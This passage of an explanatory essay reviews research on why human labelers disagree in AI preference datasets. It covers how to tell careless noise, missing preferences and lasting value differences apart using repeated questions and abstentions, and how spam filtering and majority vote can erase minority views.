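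Zhang and colleagues inferred the reasons for disagreement without asking the labelers. When three of the researchers sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. (A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.) Even perfect agreement would not have shown that they had identified the labelers' actual reasons.

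Researchers can also describe the same disagreement differently. Pan and colleagues observe that labelers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and treat that disagreement as noise that varies from item to item. Zhang and colleagues instead treat two readings of an ambiguous prompt as equally valid.

### How reward models score divided pairs

If labelers are divided about two answers, a reward model should arguably score them about equally. Zhang and colleagues trained several standard reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. In one model, which predicts HelpSteer2 scores, the two answers' scores differed by 1.57 points on average when labelers agreed on the better one and by 0.86 points when most labelers saw a tie. When some labelers significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap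 for agreement than to the gap for ties.

They also tested whether a small gap in reward could identify strongly divided pairs. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on the kind of detection score used in Bedi's audit, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training on every label instead of the majority label didn't help. A language model acting as judge had a similar problem, declaring a winner on 74 percent of the divided MultiPref pairs and 73 percent of the pairs on which labelers agreed.

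Their alternative predicts an average reward and a spread for each answer. It models a labeler's response as depending on the difference between two rewards, one drawn at random from each answer's distribution. A difference of less than 0.5 means a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference, and anything larger a significant one. Training adjusts the averages and spreads to match the predicted probability of each response to the proportion of labelers who gave it.

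This raised the detection score on MultiPref from 0.46 to 0.62 without making the model worse at predicting which answer labelers preferred. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the whole distribution of scores reached 0.65, compared with 0.48 for a standard model. These gains are useful, but a detector at this level still confuses many pairs that labelers disagreed on with pairs they agreed on.

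Learning how widely opinions of an answer vary, or its spread, also requires more than a record of which answer won. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every answer's average score and spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They propose adding labels that record whether each answer clears a low bar and a high bar. If an answer clears a bar at 0 with probability 84 percent and a bar at 1 with probability 50 percent, its average must be 1 and its spread 1. These labels still don't separate error from preference, because careless labelers and labelers with different tastes can produce the same spread.

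### Asking labelers to check their own answers

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, asked the labelers themselves which labels were mistakes. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Four trained labelers worked through 500 items. They could choose more than one label per item and wrote a sentence explaining each choice, giving 1,933 explanations in total. At least a month later, each labeler judged whether every explanation made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written it, for a total of 7,732 judgments.

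A label counted as an error if none of the labelers who gave it still accepted their own explanation when they saw it again. In one item, the passage said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement said that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two labelers answered that the passage didn't settle whether the statement was true. A third thought the statement followed from the passage, and a fourth thought it contradicted the passage. The third and fourth labelers later rejected their own explanations, so their labels counted as errors. But two of the fourth labeler's colleagues found the argument for a contradiction reasonable.

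The labelers gave 878 labels to 500 items, counting each distinct label once per item, and 129 of those labels (14.7 percent) were errors. At least one error appeared in 38 percent of the items. With only one label per item there would have been 500 labels, so the labelers gave 378 extra. Removing the errors reduces the extra labels to 249, so by this measure error accounted for roughly a third of the variation.

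The share of labels counted as errors depends heavily on who judges the explanations. If each label needed an explanation that at least two of the other three labelers accepted, 27 percent of the labels would fail. Self-review misses some errors because a labeler with a lasting false belief will approve the same bad explanation again. It can also count a change of mind as an error, when a labeler abandons a defensible answer after reading a colleague's argument. The share of errors may not apply to ordinary data, because all 500 items came from a collection on which earlier labelers had disagreed.

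Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether other methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

| How the method ranked the labels | Errors among the 100 most suspicious |
|---|---|
| At random | 15 |
| Low probability according to a model trained on the labels | 24 |
| Few of 100 crowd workers had chosen the label | 35 |
| Few of the four labelers had chosen the label | 42 |
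| GPT-4 found the explanations weak | 46 |
| Few approving judgments from the other labelers | 47 |

Counting how many crowd workers chose a label was a poor way to find errors. Of the 100 labels ranked most suspicious because few workers had chosen them, 65 were ones that someone still stood by. GPT-4 found errors almost as well as the other labelers did, but like them it could read the explanations. The labels that GPT-4 and the methods based on human judgments wrongly flagged usually belonged to items with more than one valid answer.

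Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, had newer language models both write the explanations and check them. The models explained nearly all three possible labels for every item, while people explained 1.76 on average. Dropping the labels whose explanations the models scored poorly brought the remaining labels closer to the answers of 100 crowd workers. It also improved a model trained on the data more than dropping the errors that people had identified. But a filter that brings labels closer to a crowd's answers doesn't necessarily find the labels that the people who gave them would reject, and it may discard unusual answers that someone would defend.

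### Difficult items or different people?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the same data using two definitions of error. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, error rates varied more between items than between labelers. The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, but this is partly circular, because they used the labels to identify the ambiguous items.

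When Chew and colleagues instead counted how often labelers later rejected their own labels, the rate varied a lot between labelers but hardly at all between items. In their model, a typical labeler rejects about 7 percent of their own answers, a labeler one standard deviation above that rejects about 21 percent, and a labeler one standard deviation below rejects about 2 percent. Labelers were also less likely to reject their answers to ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in this dataset mainly reflects stable differences between people, though they describe this as evidence, not proof.

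With four labelers, one unusual person could account for much of the pattern. Another result from the study suggests that the labelers who rejected more of their own answers may have been stricter judges, rather than more careless or more unusual in how they read the items. When all four judged the same explanations, the verdicts depended heavily on who was judging and little on who had written the explanation.

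### What happens when people can accept several answers

A labeler who finds two answers equally good still has to choose one if the form has no option for a tie. *Hidden Consensus*, a 2026 study by Chua, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so either date is defensible. Two labelers might accept both answers, but if one picks 1957 and the other 1963, the dataset records a disagreement. If they choose at random, this will happen half the time.

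*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) allows a rough estimate of how much disagreement rises when labelers can't call two answers equal. Two groups of labelers compared 209 pairs of answers and could rate the two answers in a pair as equal. The groups gave the same response on 70 percent of the pairs and chose opposite answers on 4.5 percent. On the remaining 25.5 percent, only one group saw a difference. If the other group had had to choose and had picked at random, about half of those pairs would have become direct conflicts, raising the rate from 4.5 to about 17 percent. Random choices on the pairs that both groups considered equal would have raised it further.

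Some labelers may have no view on how two answers compare, not even that they are equal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people sometimes answer without any underlying preference, in which case the label contains no information about what they want. Such a label is neither a mistake about the person's preference nor a preference that a system should preserve.

Instead of forcing a choice, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each AI answer separately as acceptable or not. The 107 prompts covered subjects such as religion, language and work, and three people judged three answers to each. On 85 of the prompts (79 percent), more than one answer had approval from at least two people. On 44 prompts, answers tied for the most approvals, so keeping only one winner would have meant choosing it arbitrarily. Chua and colleagues argue that forced choice can also make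 agreement look stronger than it is, because it always produces a winner and hides the support for the other answers.

The 79 percent figure mostly reflects how willing participants were to approve answers, and gives little evidence that they agreed on which ones deserved it. Participants marked 65 percent of all the answers as acceptable. If each judgment had been an independent draw with a 65 percent chance of approval, about 80 percent of the prompts would still have had more than one answer with majority support. The individual responses support the point about forced choice more directly, since in 225 of 321 cases a participant accepted more than one answer to the same prompt.

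The sample is also small and unusual. Fifteen of the 20 participants were women, and the researchers chose topics on which people's backgrounds were likely to matter. Each prompt had only three judges, so one person changing their mind could create or remove a majority. Chua and colleagues do not present their results as an estimate for Malaysia as a whole.

A person can also find two answers acceptable and still strongly prefer one. A user might tolerate both a 50-word and a 350-word reply but want the short one every time. A comparison would record this preference, but rating each reply separately as "acceptable" or "not acceptable" would miss it.

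### Does disagreement follow demographic groups?

Random slips should not follow demographic lines, so a consistent difference between groups would be evidence of something other than carelessness. Most preference datasets have too few labels per item to look for such a difference. DICES, a dataset of safety judgments about chatbot conversations, has 123 labelers for each of 350 conversations in one part and about 73 for each of 990 in another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) summarizes the DICES findings as substantial disagreement that demographic factors systematically predicted.

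PRISM, another dataset of opinions about AI answers, has a broader range of participants, with 1,500 people from 75 countries. Chua and colleagues cite it as evidence that preferences depend on the person and the context. This range helps find differences that a survey of one country would miss, but PRISM averages only 20 people per country, too few to establish what most people in any one country prefer.

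Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, measured how much of the disagreement in DICES and two other datasets they could attribute to particular groups. Their measure of polarization detects separate peaks in the ratings. Suppose 40 percent of labelers rate a comment 1 out of 5, 30 percent rate it 5, and 10 percent choose each rating in between. The smaller peak rises 20 percentage points above the rating next to it. Dividing 20 by the main peak's height of 40 gives a polarization of 0.5. The measure ranges from 0 for a single peak to 1 for two equal peaks with nothing between them.

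They then compared polarization within each group to polarization within random groups of the same size, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the DICES question about bias, all statistically significant effects were between about −0.13 and 0.13. The effect for African American labelers was negative in one part of DICES and positive in the other. It isn't clear how to interpret the signs, because the published formula contradicts the paper's explanation of it. In a larger dataset of toxicity ratings, the effects were 0.21 for African American labelers and 0.53 for transgender labelers, but the transgender figure is based on only 31 data points.

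Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's results support the claim that ethnicity and gender are associated with some of the disagreement, and most of the measured effects are small. They don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that these characteristics consistently cause polarization. An effect that is small overall can still be large on particular items. If women rate one comment as toxic and another as harmless, and men do the reverse, the two groups will look identical when a researcher pools each group's ratings across both comments.

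Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found comments whose polarization no grouping of the labelers could explain. For example, if five people give ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, any three of them will still have a gap between their ratings. They suggest that such a small panel may lack the group that would explain the pattern. In DICES, by contrast, they could always find a group without polarization. This is weak evidence about real social groups, because among 70 or more people choosing from a few options, at least three will always agree.

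When groups of labelers disagree, one group may still be wrong by its own standards. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos note that most labelers may miss coded language that members of the targeted minority recognize. In that case the majority's labels are wrong, and averaging would preserve the error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, adds that ambiguous wording can lead groups to interpret the same text differently, so both the item and the labelers may contribute to the disagreement.

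Disagreement that follows no demographic pattern is not necessarily error. Two people of the same age, race and gender can want answers of different lengths. In the mental health study, experts' disagreements about AI safety were "framework-based and normative rather than demographic", meaning that the experts applied different professional and ethical standards.

### How each design would treat the same vote

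The table applies each design to the earlier example of a labeler who picks the shorter of two answers, but here most other labelers pick the longer one.

| Design | Accidental click | Missed factual error | Prefers short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Counts as disagreement | Counts as disagreement | Counts as disagreement |
| Researchers infer the reason | Likely to look like a preference about length | May look like a preference about length | Looks like a preference about length |
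| Labelers review their own explanations | Probably noticed when writing or rereading the explanation | Noticed if a colleague's explanation mentions it | Labeler stands by the choice |
| People rate each answer separately | May mark an answer wrongly | May accept the faulty answer | May accept both, hiding the preference |
| Comparison of demographic groups | No consistent pattern | A pattern if some groups notice the error more often | A pattern only if groups differ in taste |

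Self-review separates these cases best, but it takes much more work than clicking a label once. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, the four labelers each spent about 41 hours on 500 items.

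## What data can tell noise from lasting disagreement?

Asking labelers the same question twice shows how much of their disagreement is noise, and letting them decline to choose shows how often they have no preference. Most preference datasets contain only one forced choice per labeler for each comparison, and often don't identify the labeler.

### Three explanations for an even split

Suppose 1,000 anonymous labelers compare answers A and B, and half of them pick A. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that three different populations fit this result. The labelers may all be unsure, each as likely to pick A as B every time. They may be split into two equal camps, each certain of its choice. Or they may have no preference and have clicked at random because the form required an answer.

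| Labelers | Share picking A | Two labelers disagree | A labeler contradicts themselves | Decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unsure | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two certain camps | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preferences | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices show only the share of labels favoring A, which determines the rate of disagreement between labelers. If that share is 50 percent, the labelers may all be unsure, be split into two camps, or have no preference. Another 1,000 labels would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't help tell these cases apart. A developer should respond to each case differently. If everyone is unsure, averaging the labels is reasonable. If there are two camps, each could get the answers it prefers. If nobody has a preference, the developer should drop the comparison or ask a better question.

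The same problem affects uneven splits. Let m be a labeler's chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B, so it runs from −1 to 1. Saravanan and colleagues define three numbers for each comparison:

- μ, the average of m over all labelers
- τ, the variance of m between labelers, which measures lasting disagreement
- α, the average chance that a labeler has no preference.

Anonymous forced choices provably determine μ but leave τ and α open within limits. If 70 percent of labelers pick A, then μ is 0.4, and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84. As many as 60 percent of the labelers could have no preference, since 40 percent who always pick A and 60 percent who guess would produce the same split. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar ambiguity in behavior that remains however much behavior a learner sees, but this one shrinks if labelers answer a second time.

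### What a second answer adds

If a labeler picks A with probability p, they contradict themselves with probability 2p(1 − p). Since m = 2p − 1, this equals (1 − m²)/2. Averaged over all labelers, the chance of self-contradiction is therefore (1 − the average of m²)/2. The chance that two different labelers disagree is (1 − μ²)/2. Subtracting the first from the second gives

disagreement between labelers − disagreement with oneself = (average of m² − μ²)/2 = τ/2.

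Suppose two labelers disagree 40 percent of the time, and a labeler contradicts their own earlier answer 15 percent of the time. The difference is 0.25, so τ is 0.5. If labelers contradicted themselves 40 percent of the time, τ would be 0, and there would be no evidence that they wanted different things.

In the early RLHF work, labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time and disagreed the other 27 percent. The average τ could be anything from 0 to 0.54, depending on how often labelers would have contradicted themselves.

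The value of τ doesn't show how many people are in the minority. Disagreement rates of 40 and 15 percent could come from a population in which 77 percent prefer A, 23 percent prefer B, and everyone picks the wrong answer by accident 8 percent of the time. They could also come from a population in which 57 percent always pick A, 13 percent always pick B, and 30 percent have no preference. Both populations pick A about 72 percent of the time and have a τ of 0.5.

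Letting labelers decline to choose would distinguish these two populations, because nobody in the first would decline and 30 percent of the second would. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats identify τ, that abstentions identify α, and that a developer needs both kinds of data to learn all three numbers. Distinguishing someone who finds the answers equally good from someone who can't compare them would take two buttons, because a single "no preference" button records both responses the same way.

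### How reliable would the estimate be?

Saravanan and colleagues tested this on 360 simulated comparisons. A third were mostly noise, a third had lasting disagreement, and a third had many labelers with no preference. With forced choices alone, their rule did no better than chance. Adding repeats let it identify the lasting disagreement, and adding abstentions let it identify the missing preferences, but it needed both to sort all three kinds reliably. The simulated labelers followed the theory's assumptions exactly, so the test mainly checks the calculation.

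Real labelers may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes noise look like lasting disagreement. If 1,000 unsure people all repeated their first answers, they would look like two camps of people who were sure of their views. Waiting longer before asking again reduces this problem, but it gives people more time to change their minds, and a real change of taste looks like noise.

The theory also assumes that people without a preference choose at random when forced to choose. If they tend to click the first answer instead, forced choices no longer identify even μ. A 70 to 30 split could then mean that nobody has a preference and 70 percent clicked the first answer.

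Estimating τ for a single comparison takes many labelers. If 100 people each answered the comparison above twice, the measured rate of self-contradiction would typically be off by about 3.6 percentage points, and τ by about 0.07. Most datasets have only a few labels per comparison. Developers could still have labelers repeat a sample of comparisons to estimate the average τ, but the average wouldn't show which comparisons divide people.

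### Two judgments from each person

Anonymous labels can also fail to show which answer is better for the population as a whole. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) ranks answers by their average reward across everyone, and proves that no method can reliably learn this ranking from anonymous comparisons if people have at least two different reward functions.

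Suppose A is worth 2 more than B to 60 percent of people, and B is worth 4 more than A to the other 40 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 54 percent of labels favor A, although B's average reward is higher by 0.4. The labels would look the same if A were worth 0.14 more than B to everyone.

In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but medium summaries win slightly more than half of their comparisons with each of the others. DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons, so it favors medium summaries.

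Their remedy is to record two judgments from each person, which can be about different comparisons. A model learns from these pairs how one judgment by a person predicts another. The developer then uses it to predict what would happen if the same person judged one comparison twice. Let J₁ be the predicted chance that they pick B both times, and J₂ the chance that they pick B and then A. The overall chance of picking B is J₁ + J₂, so

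J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

is the variance between people in their chance of picking B. This equals τ/4 in Saravanan and colleagues' notation. No labeler has to see the same comparison twice, but the estimate is only as good as the model's predictions.

Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO. In a simulation with three types of people, ordinary DPO favored compromise responses, while the corrected version favored the responses with the highest average reward. The correction is approximate, so to find the best policy exactly, they use a label from every type of person on every comparison. They prove that even with these labels, a method of this kind has to ignore every comparison on which the types disagree if there are more than three types. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results.

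Average reward is also a debatable target. Shirali and colleagues assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so a person who answers more consistently appears to care more. That person may just be more careful, in which case the average would give their preferences too much weight.

### Do labelers contradict themselves?

Survey researchers have used repeated questions for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were close to random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar instability in two datasets about AI.

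In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants talked to language models about subjects they chose and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar items that the same person had rated and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20 percent of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36 percent in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent. The median labeler's inconsistency rate was 56 percent in PRISM and 37 percent in PluriHarms.

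The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. A robustness check in the same paper uses the same similarity threshold but lists 43,933 pairs, 55 percent of them inconsistent. The higher rate fits better with the reported average difference of 23.7 points. If 80 percent of the differences were below 15 points, the other 20 percent would have to average more than 58.

Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves, because many of the pairs involve different answers, which people can reasonably rate differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In 44 of those 65, the answers also came from the same model.

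### The 44 repeated cases

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought had caused the inconsistency.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | 25 (57%) | A reply to "Hello" that offered help, rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement problem | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
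| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

One person gave all three ratings in the greeting example, and it is hard to think of a stable preference about greetings that would produce them. The change from 87 to 54 is easier to understand, because a neutral reply can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the person has in mind, as research on constructed preferences would predict.

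But the percentages are weak evidence about labelers in general. The 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, so we can't tell how often people rated an identical answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't estimate how common missing attitudes are. The sample is also small enough for one person to matter, since three ratings of the greeting form three pairs, which would be 3 of the 44 cases.

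The classification relies on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks under "no real attitude", and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They see this pattern as support for their categories, but they assigned the categories partly by type of content, so we would expect a strong association. They concede that someone with no attitude and someone with a very unstable preference might behave identically.

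The way PRISM collects ratings suggests other explanations. A participant's opening message gets up to four answers from different models, so the same greeting from a model could look good beside three poor answers and dull beside three better ones. Later messages get two answers from the same model, and the participant rates them together. If the two are identical, the participant rates the same text twice in one sitting, so some of the 44 cases may not come from separate occasions. Kirk and colleagues hide the numerical score from participants and acknowledge that ratings on such a scale are noisy.

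### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered three pairs equivalent, and for the other four they decided which prompt people should rate as more harmful.

Two of the prompts considered equivalent asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. Across the three equivalent pairs, about 17 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

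Some of these differences may reflect the prompts' content. The first reactor prompt, which mentioned ignoring alarms, received an average rating of 80, while the second, which asked about maximizing power output, received 65. Labelers as a group therefore seem to have thought the wording mattered. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the paper recommends independent validation.

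The headline inconsistency rate of 36 percent includes differences that the researchers expected. On the four pairs of prompts that were not equivalent, about 106 pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers thought correct. These make up nearly half of the 240 inconsistencies. A stricter count includes only differences above 30 points on equivalent prompts and differences above 15 points in the wrong direction on the others. By that count, 78 of the 673 pairs of ratings, or about 12 percent, are inconsistent.

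### What happened when inconsistent labelers were dropped

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts and raised average ratings by more than 13 points, but the results in the paper's appendix support smaller effects.

They split the labelers into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then simulated panels of five, drawn from everyone or from one half. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11 percent), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6 percent figure seems to add these together, although only the first result comes from dropping inconsistent labelers.

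The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. Verdicts are also unusually easy to change in this dataset because Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts, aiming to take 64 percent from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

It is also unclear whether the people in the less consistent half were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by how much that person's ratings would vary in random groups of prompts. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a labeler who notices the differences will get a higher inconsistency score than one who rates every prompt on the theme the same.

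This measure may also favor people who give high ratings, because their scores have less room to vary near the top of the scale. Dividing by each person's usual variation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a labeler gives five prompts about weapons 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, and five mostly harmless prompts 0, 0, 10, 10 and 20. A stricter labeler gives each prompt twice that score, up to the maximum of 100.

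| Labeler | Prompts about weapons | Other prompts | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 | 0, 0, 10, 10, 20 | 0.55 |
| Strict | 60, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 20, 20, 40 | 0.17 |

Both labelers rank the prompts by the same standard, and both might give identical ratings if we asked them again. But the lenient one looks three times as inconsistent, and dropping that labeler would raise the average rating. In PluriHarms, people with higher inconsistency scores gave lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that unstable judgments are biased towards leniency. The limit of the scale could explain at least part of the correlation, and having people rate the same prompts again would help show how much.

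### Replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that labelers were not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that they varied with the wording and type of content. This makes general carelessness less likely, but someone who passes an attention check can still lose concentration on a particular item.

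They also consider the objection that better statistical models could absorb the noise. They accept that a model could include extra terms for each labeler and item, but argue that a label should be discarded if the labeler has no preference, whereas the question should be improved if the preference depends on its wording. Treating both cases as noise, they argue, would hide this difference. This argument agrees with Saravanan and colleagues' result and doesn't depend on the disputed percentages. They also argue that noise models can't easily handle a bias towards leniency, but this argument is weaker because it relies on the inconsistency score.

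They argue that systematic inconsistencies do not average out over many labels. Repeating 5 percent of the items in a $5,000 labeling job would add $250. They recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and giving each labeler 15 to 20 repeats. That many repeats would catch someone who answers at random, but it is too few to measure consistency precisely. If a labeler contradicts themselves 15 percent of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats will typically be off by about 8 percentage points.

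They agree that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering by consistency would produce better reward models.

Li and colleagues interpret the same PluriHarms ratings differently, arguing that disagreement about harm reflects people's different values. They found that people who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, while more educated people tended to give lower ones. This suggests that some of the disagreement is lasting. But labelers' traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. Because each person rated each prompt only once, the data can't show how much of the rest is noise.

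### Lasting disagreement can still be a mistake

Suppose 30 percent of labelers always pick an answer because they overlook an error in it, and the other 70 percent always reject it. Two labelers chosen at random will disagree 42 percent of the time, nobody will contradict themselves, and τ will be 0.84. The numbers would be the same if the 30 percent had noticed the error and preferred the answer anyway.

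Saravanan and colleagues point out that τ includes stable differences in how people understand the task, so they don't claim that lasting disagreement reflects legitimate values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of asking labelers which answer is more helpful. One labeler might take this to mean more informative, and another more emotionally supportive. Their labels could differ consistently for months even if they agreed about what makes a good answer. Clearer instructions would fix this, but repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the need for them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing labelers about how they interpret the criteria.

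Some lasting errors are easier to find. If a labeler always clicks the answer on the left, swapping the two answers before asking again will expose the habit.

Unstable answers can also be informative. Someone who picks A three times out of four may have a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable. Discarding everyone who sometimes changes their answer would leave mostly people with strong opinions.

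When a labeler may have chosen an answer because they overlooked a factual error in it, a developer could point out the error and ask them to choose again. If the labeler switches, the first choice was probably based on a false belief. If they don't, they may value something else about the answer, or they may not accept that it contains an error.

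## When does filtering remove minority preferences?

Filtering is most likely to remove minority preferences when it scores labelers by how often they agree with each other. Majority vote is the simplest example, since it discards every label that disagrees with the majority.

Suppose 20 percent of labelers consistently prefer blunt answers and the rest prefer tactful ones. A developer draws labelers at random for each pair of answers, and nobody makes a mistake. With five labels per pair, the blunt answer wins only if at least three come from the minority, which happens about 6 percent of the time.

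| Labels per pair | How often a 20 percent minority wins | How often a 40 percent minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% |
| 5 | 6% | 32% |
| 11 | 1% | 25% |

Collecting more labels for each pair makes majority vote a better guide to what most people want, but the result reflects minority preferences less often. Some projects go further and keep only items with unanimous labels. With five labels per pair, that rule would keep about a third of these pairs, and the blunt answer would win in about one in a thousand of the pairs kept.

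### How a dissenter can look worse than a spam labeler

Removing a labeler discards all their labels, including the ones nobody disputes. Suppose 100 labelers each judge whether 100 chatbot replies are safe. Ninety are careful, and ten are spam labelers, of whom five click at random and five always click "safe". The careful labelers all agree that 50 replies are safe and 20 are unsafe. They split on the other 30 replies, which 70 of them label "safe" and 20 label "unsafe".

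| Labelers | Number | Agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority view | 70 | 100% |
| Always click "safe" | 5 | 80% |
| Careful, minority view | 20 | 70% |
| Click at random | 5 | About 50% |

A filter that removes the five labelers with the lowest agreement works well because it catches the random clickers. If it removes the lowest 25, it also removes the entire minority but keeps the people who always click "safe". The recorded share of objections on the 30 divided replies then falls from more than a fifth to zero.

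Whether filtering removes the minority depends on how many replies people judge differently because of their values. The minority disagrees with the majority on the 30 divided replies, and the spam labelers, who always click "safe", disagree with it on the 20 clearly unsafe ones. If only five replies were divided, the minority would agree with the majority 95 percent of the time, and a 90 percent cutoff would remove only the spam labelers.

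The effect of filtering also depends on whether the same people dissent every time. The minority gave 600 dissenting labels, 20 on each divided reply. If all 90 careful labelers had shared these equally, each would have dissented on six or seven replies and stayed above a 90 percent cutoff. When the dissent comes from one community, the filter also removes that community's other judgments, such as labels that identify coded insults outsiders miss.

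With only a few labels per item, a developer may not notice the minority. If 20 percent of labelers object to a reply and five people judge it, at most one will object about 74 percent of the time, and a single objection looks like a mistake. In simulations, *NUTMEG* (2025) likewise found that some items may have too few minority labelers to distinguish real disagreement from spam.

### Testing filters on known spam labelers

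Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three filters on real data. They needed datasets that still included the answers of known spam labelers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. For most of the others, either no one had recorded who the spam labelers were or the data was no longer available. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the preference datasets discussed earlier, have no such record.

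One of the two was DICES-350, the part of DICES with 123 labelers, 19 of them known spam labelers. The other was a survey that asked 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 16 questions about their work there. Forty of those workers are known spam labelers.

Each filter gives every labeler a reliability score. MACE bases it on how often the labeler seems to be spamming. CrowdTruth multiplies a labeler's agreement with other labelers by their agreement with the combined answers, and counts disagreement less on ambiguous items. The third filter uses the labeler's average Cohen's kappa with the other labelers. Fleisig and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring labelers, gradually increasing the number removed.

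In DICES, assuming that nobody was a spam labeler was correct for 85 percent of labelers. MACE and kappa were more accurate than that only when they removed fewer than 10 percent of labelers, and they were most accurate when they removed 2 to 4 percent. CrowdTruth's accuracy soon fell below 85 percent as it removed more labelers. In the worker survey, no filter did better than keeping everyone.

The study also measured how far filtering moved the average answer from that of the genuine labelers. Removing fewer than 5 percent of labelers worked best, and beyond that every filter moved the average further away. The filters generally reduced the variety of answers, CrowdTruth most of all. Removing labelers at random didn't, so the loss of variety wasn't just a result of having fewer labelers.

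However, a 5 percent limit leaves most of the spam in place. A developer could remove at most six people from DICES and ten from the survey, so at least 13 known spam labelers would remain in DICES and at least 30 in the survey.

The filters missed so many spam labelers because most of them answered like everyone else. Those who stood out were more repetitive than genuine labelers, not more random. Fleisig and colleagues confirmed that this difference matters by adding artificial spam. All three filters were good at finding labelers who clicked at random, but when the artificial labelers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets. MACE found all of them in DICES but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so a person who always gave it seemed perfectly competent.

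Two small datasets can't show how often this happens elsewhere. The datasets' creators also judged who was spamming partly from the labelers' answers, and they may have classified some people as spammers because their answers were repetitive. That would make the finding about repetition partly circular. Genuine labelers also make mistakes, so some of the variety that the filters removed was probably error.

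### What majority vote erases, group by group

A low reliability score doesn't show what the labeler objected to. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to find out by fitting simple rules to the DICES labels. Each rule lists features of a conversation that together lead a labeler to call the chatbot's reply unsafe.

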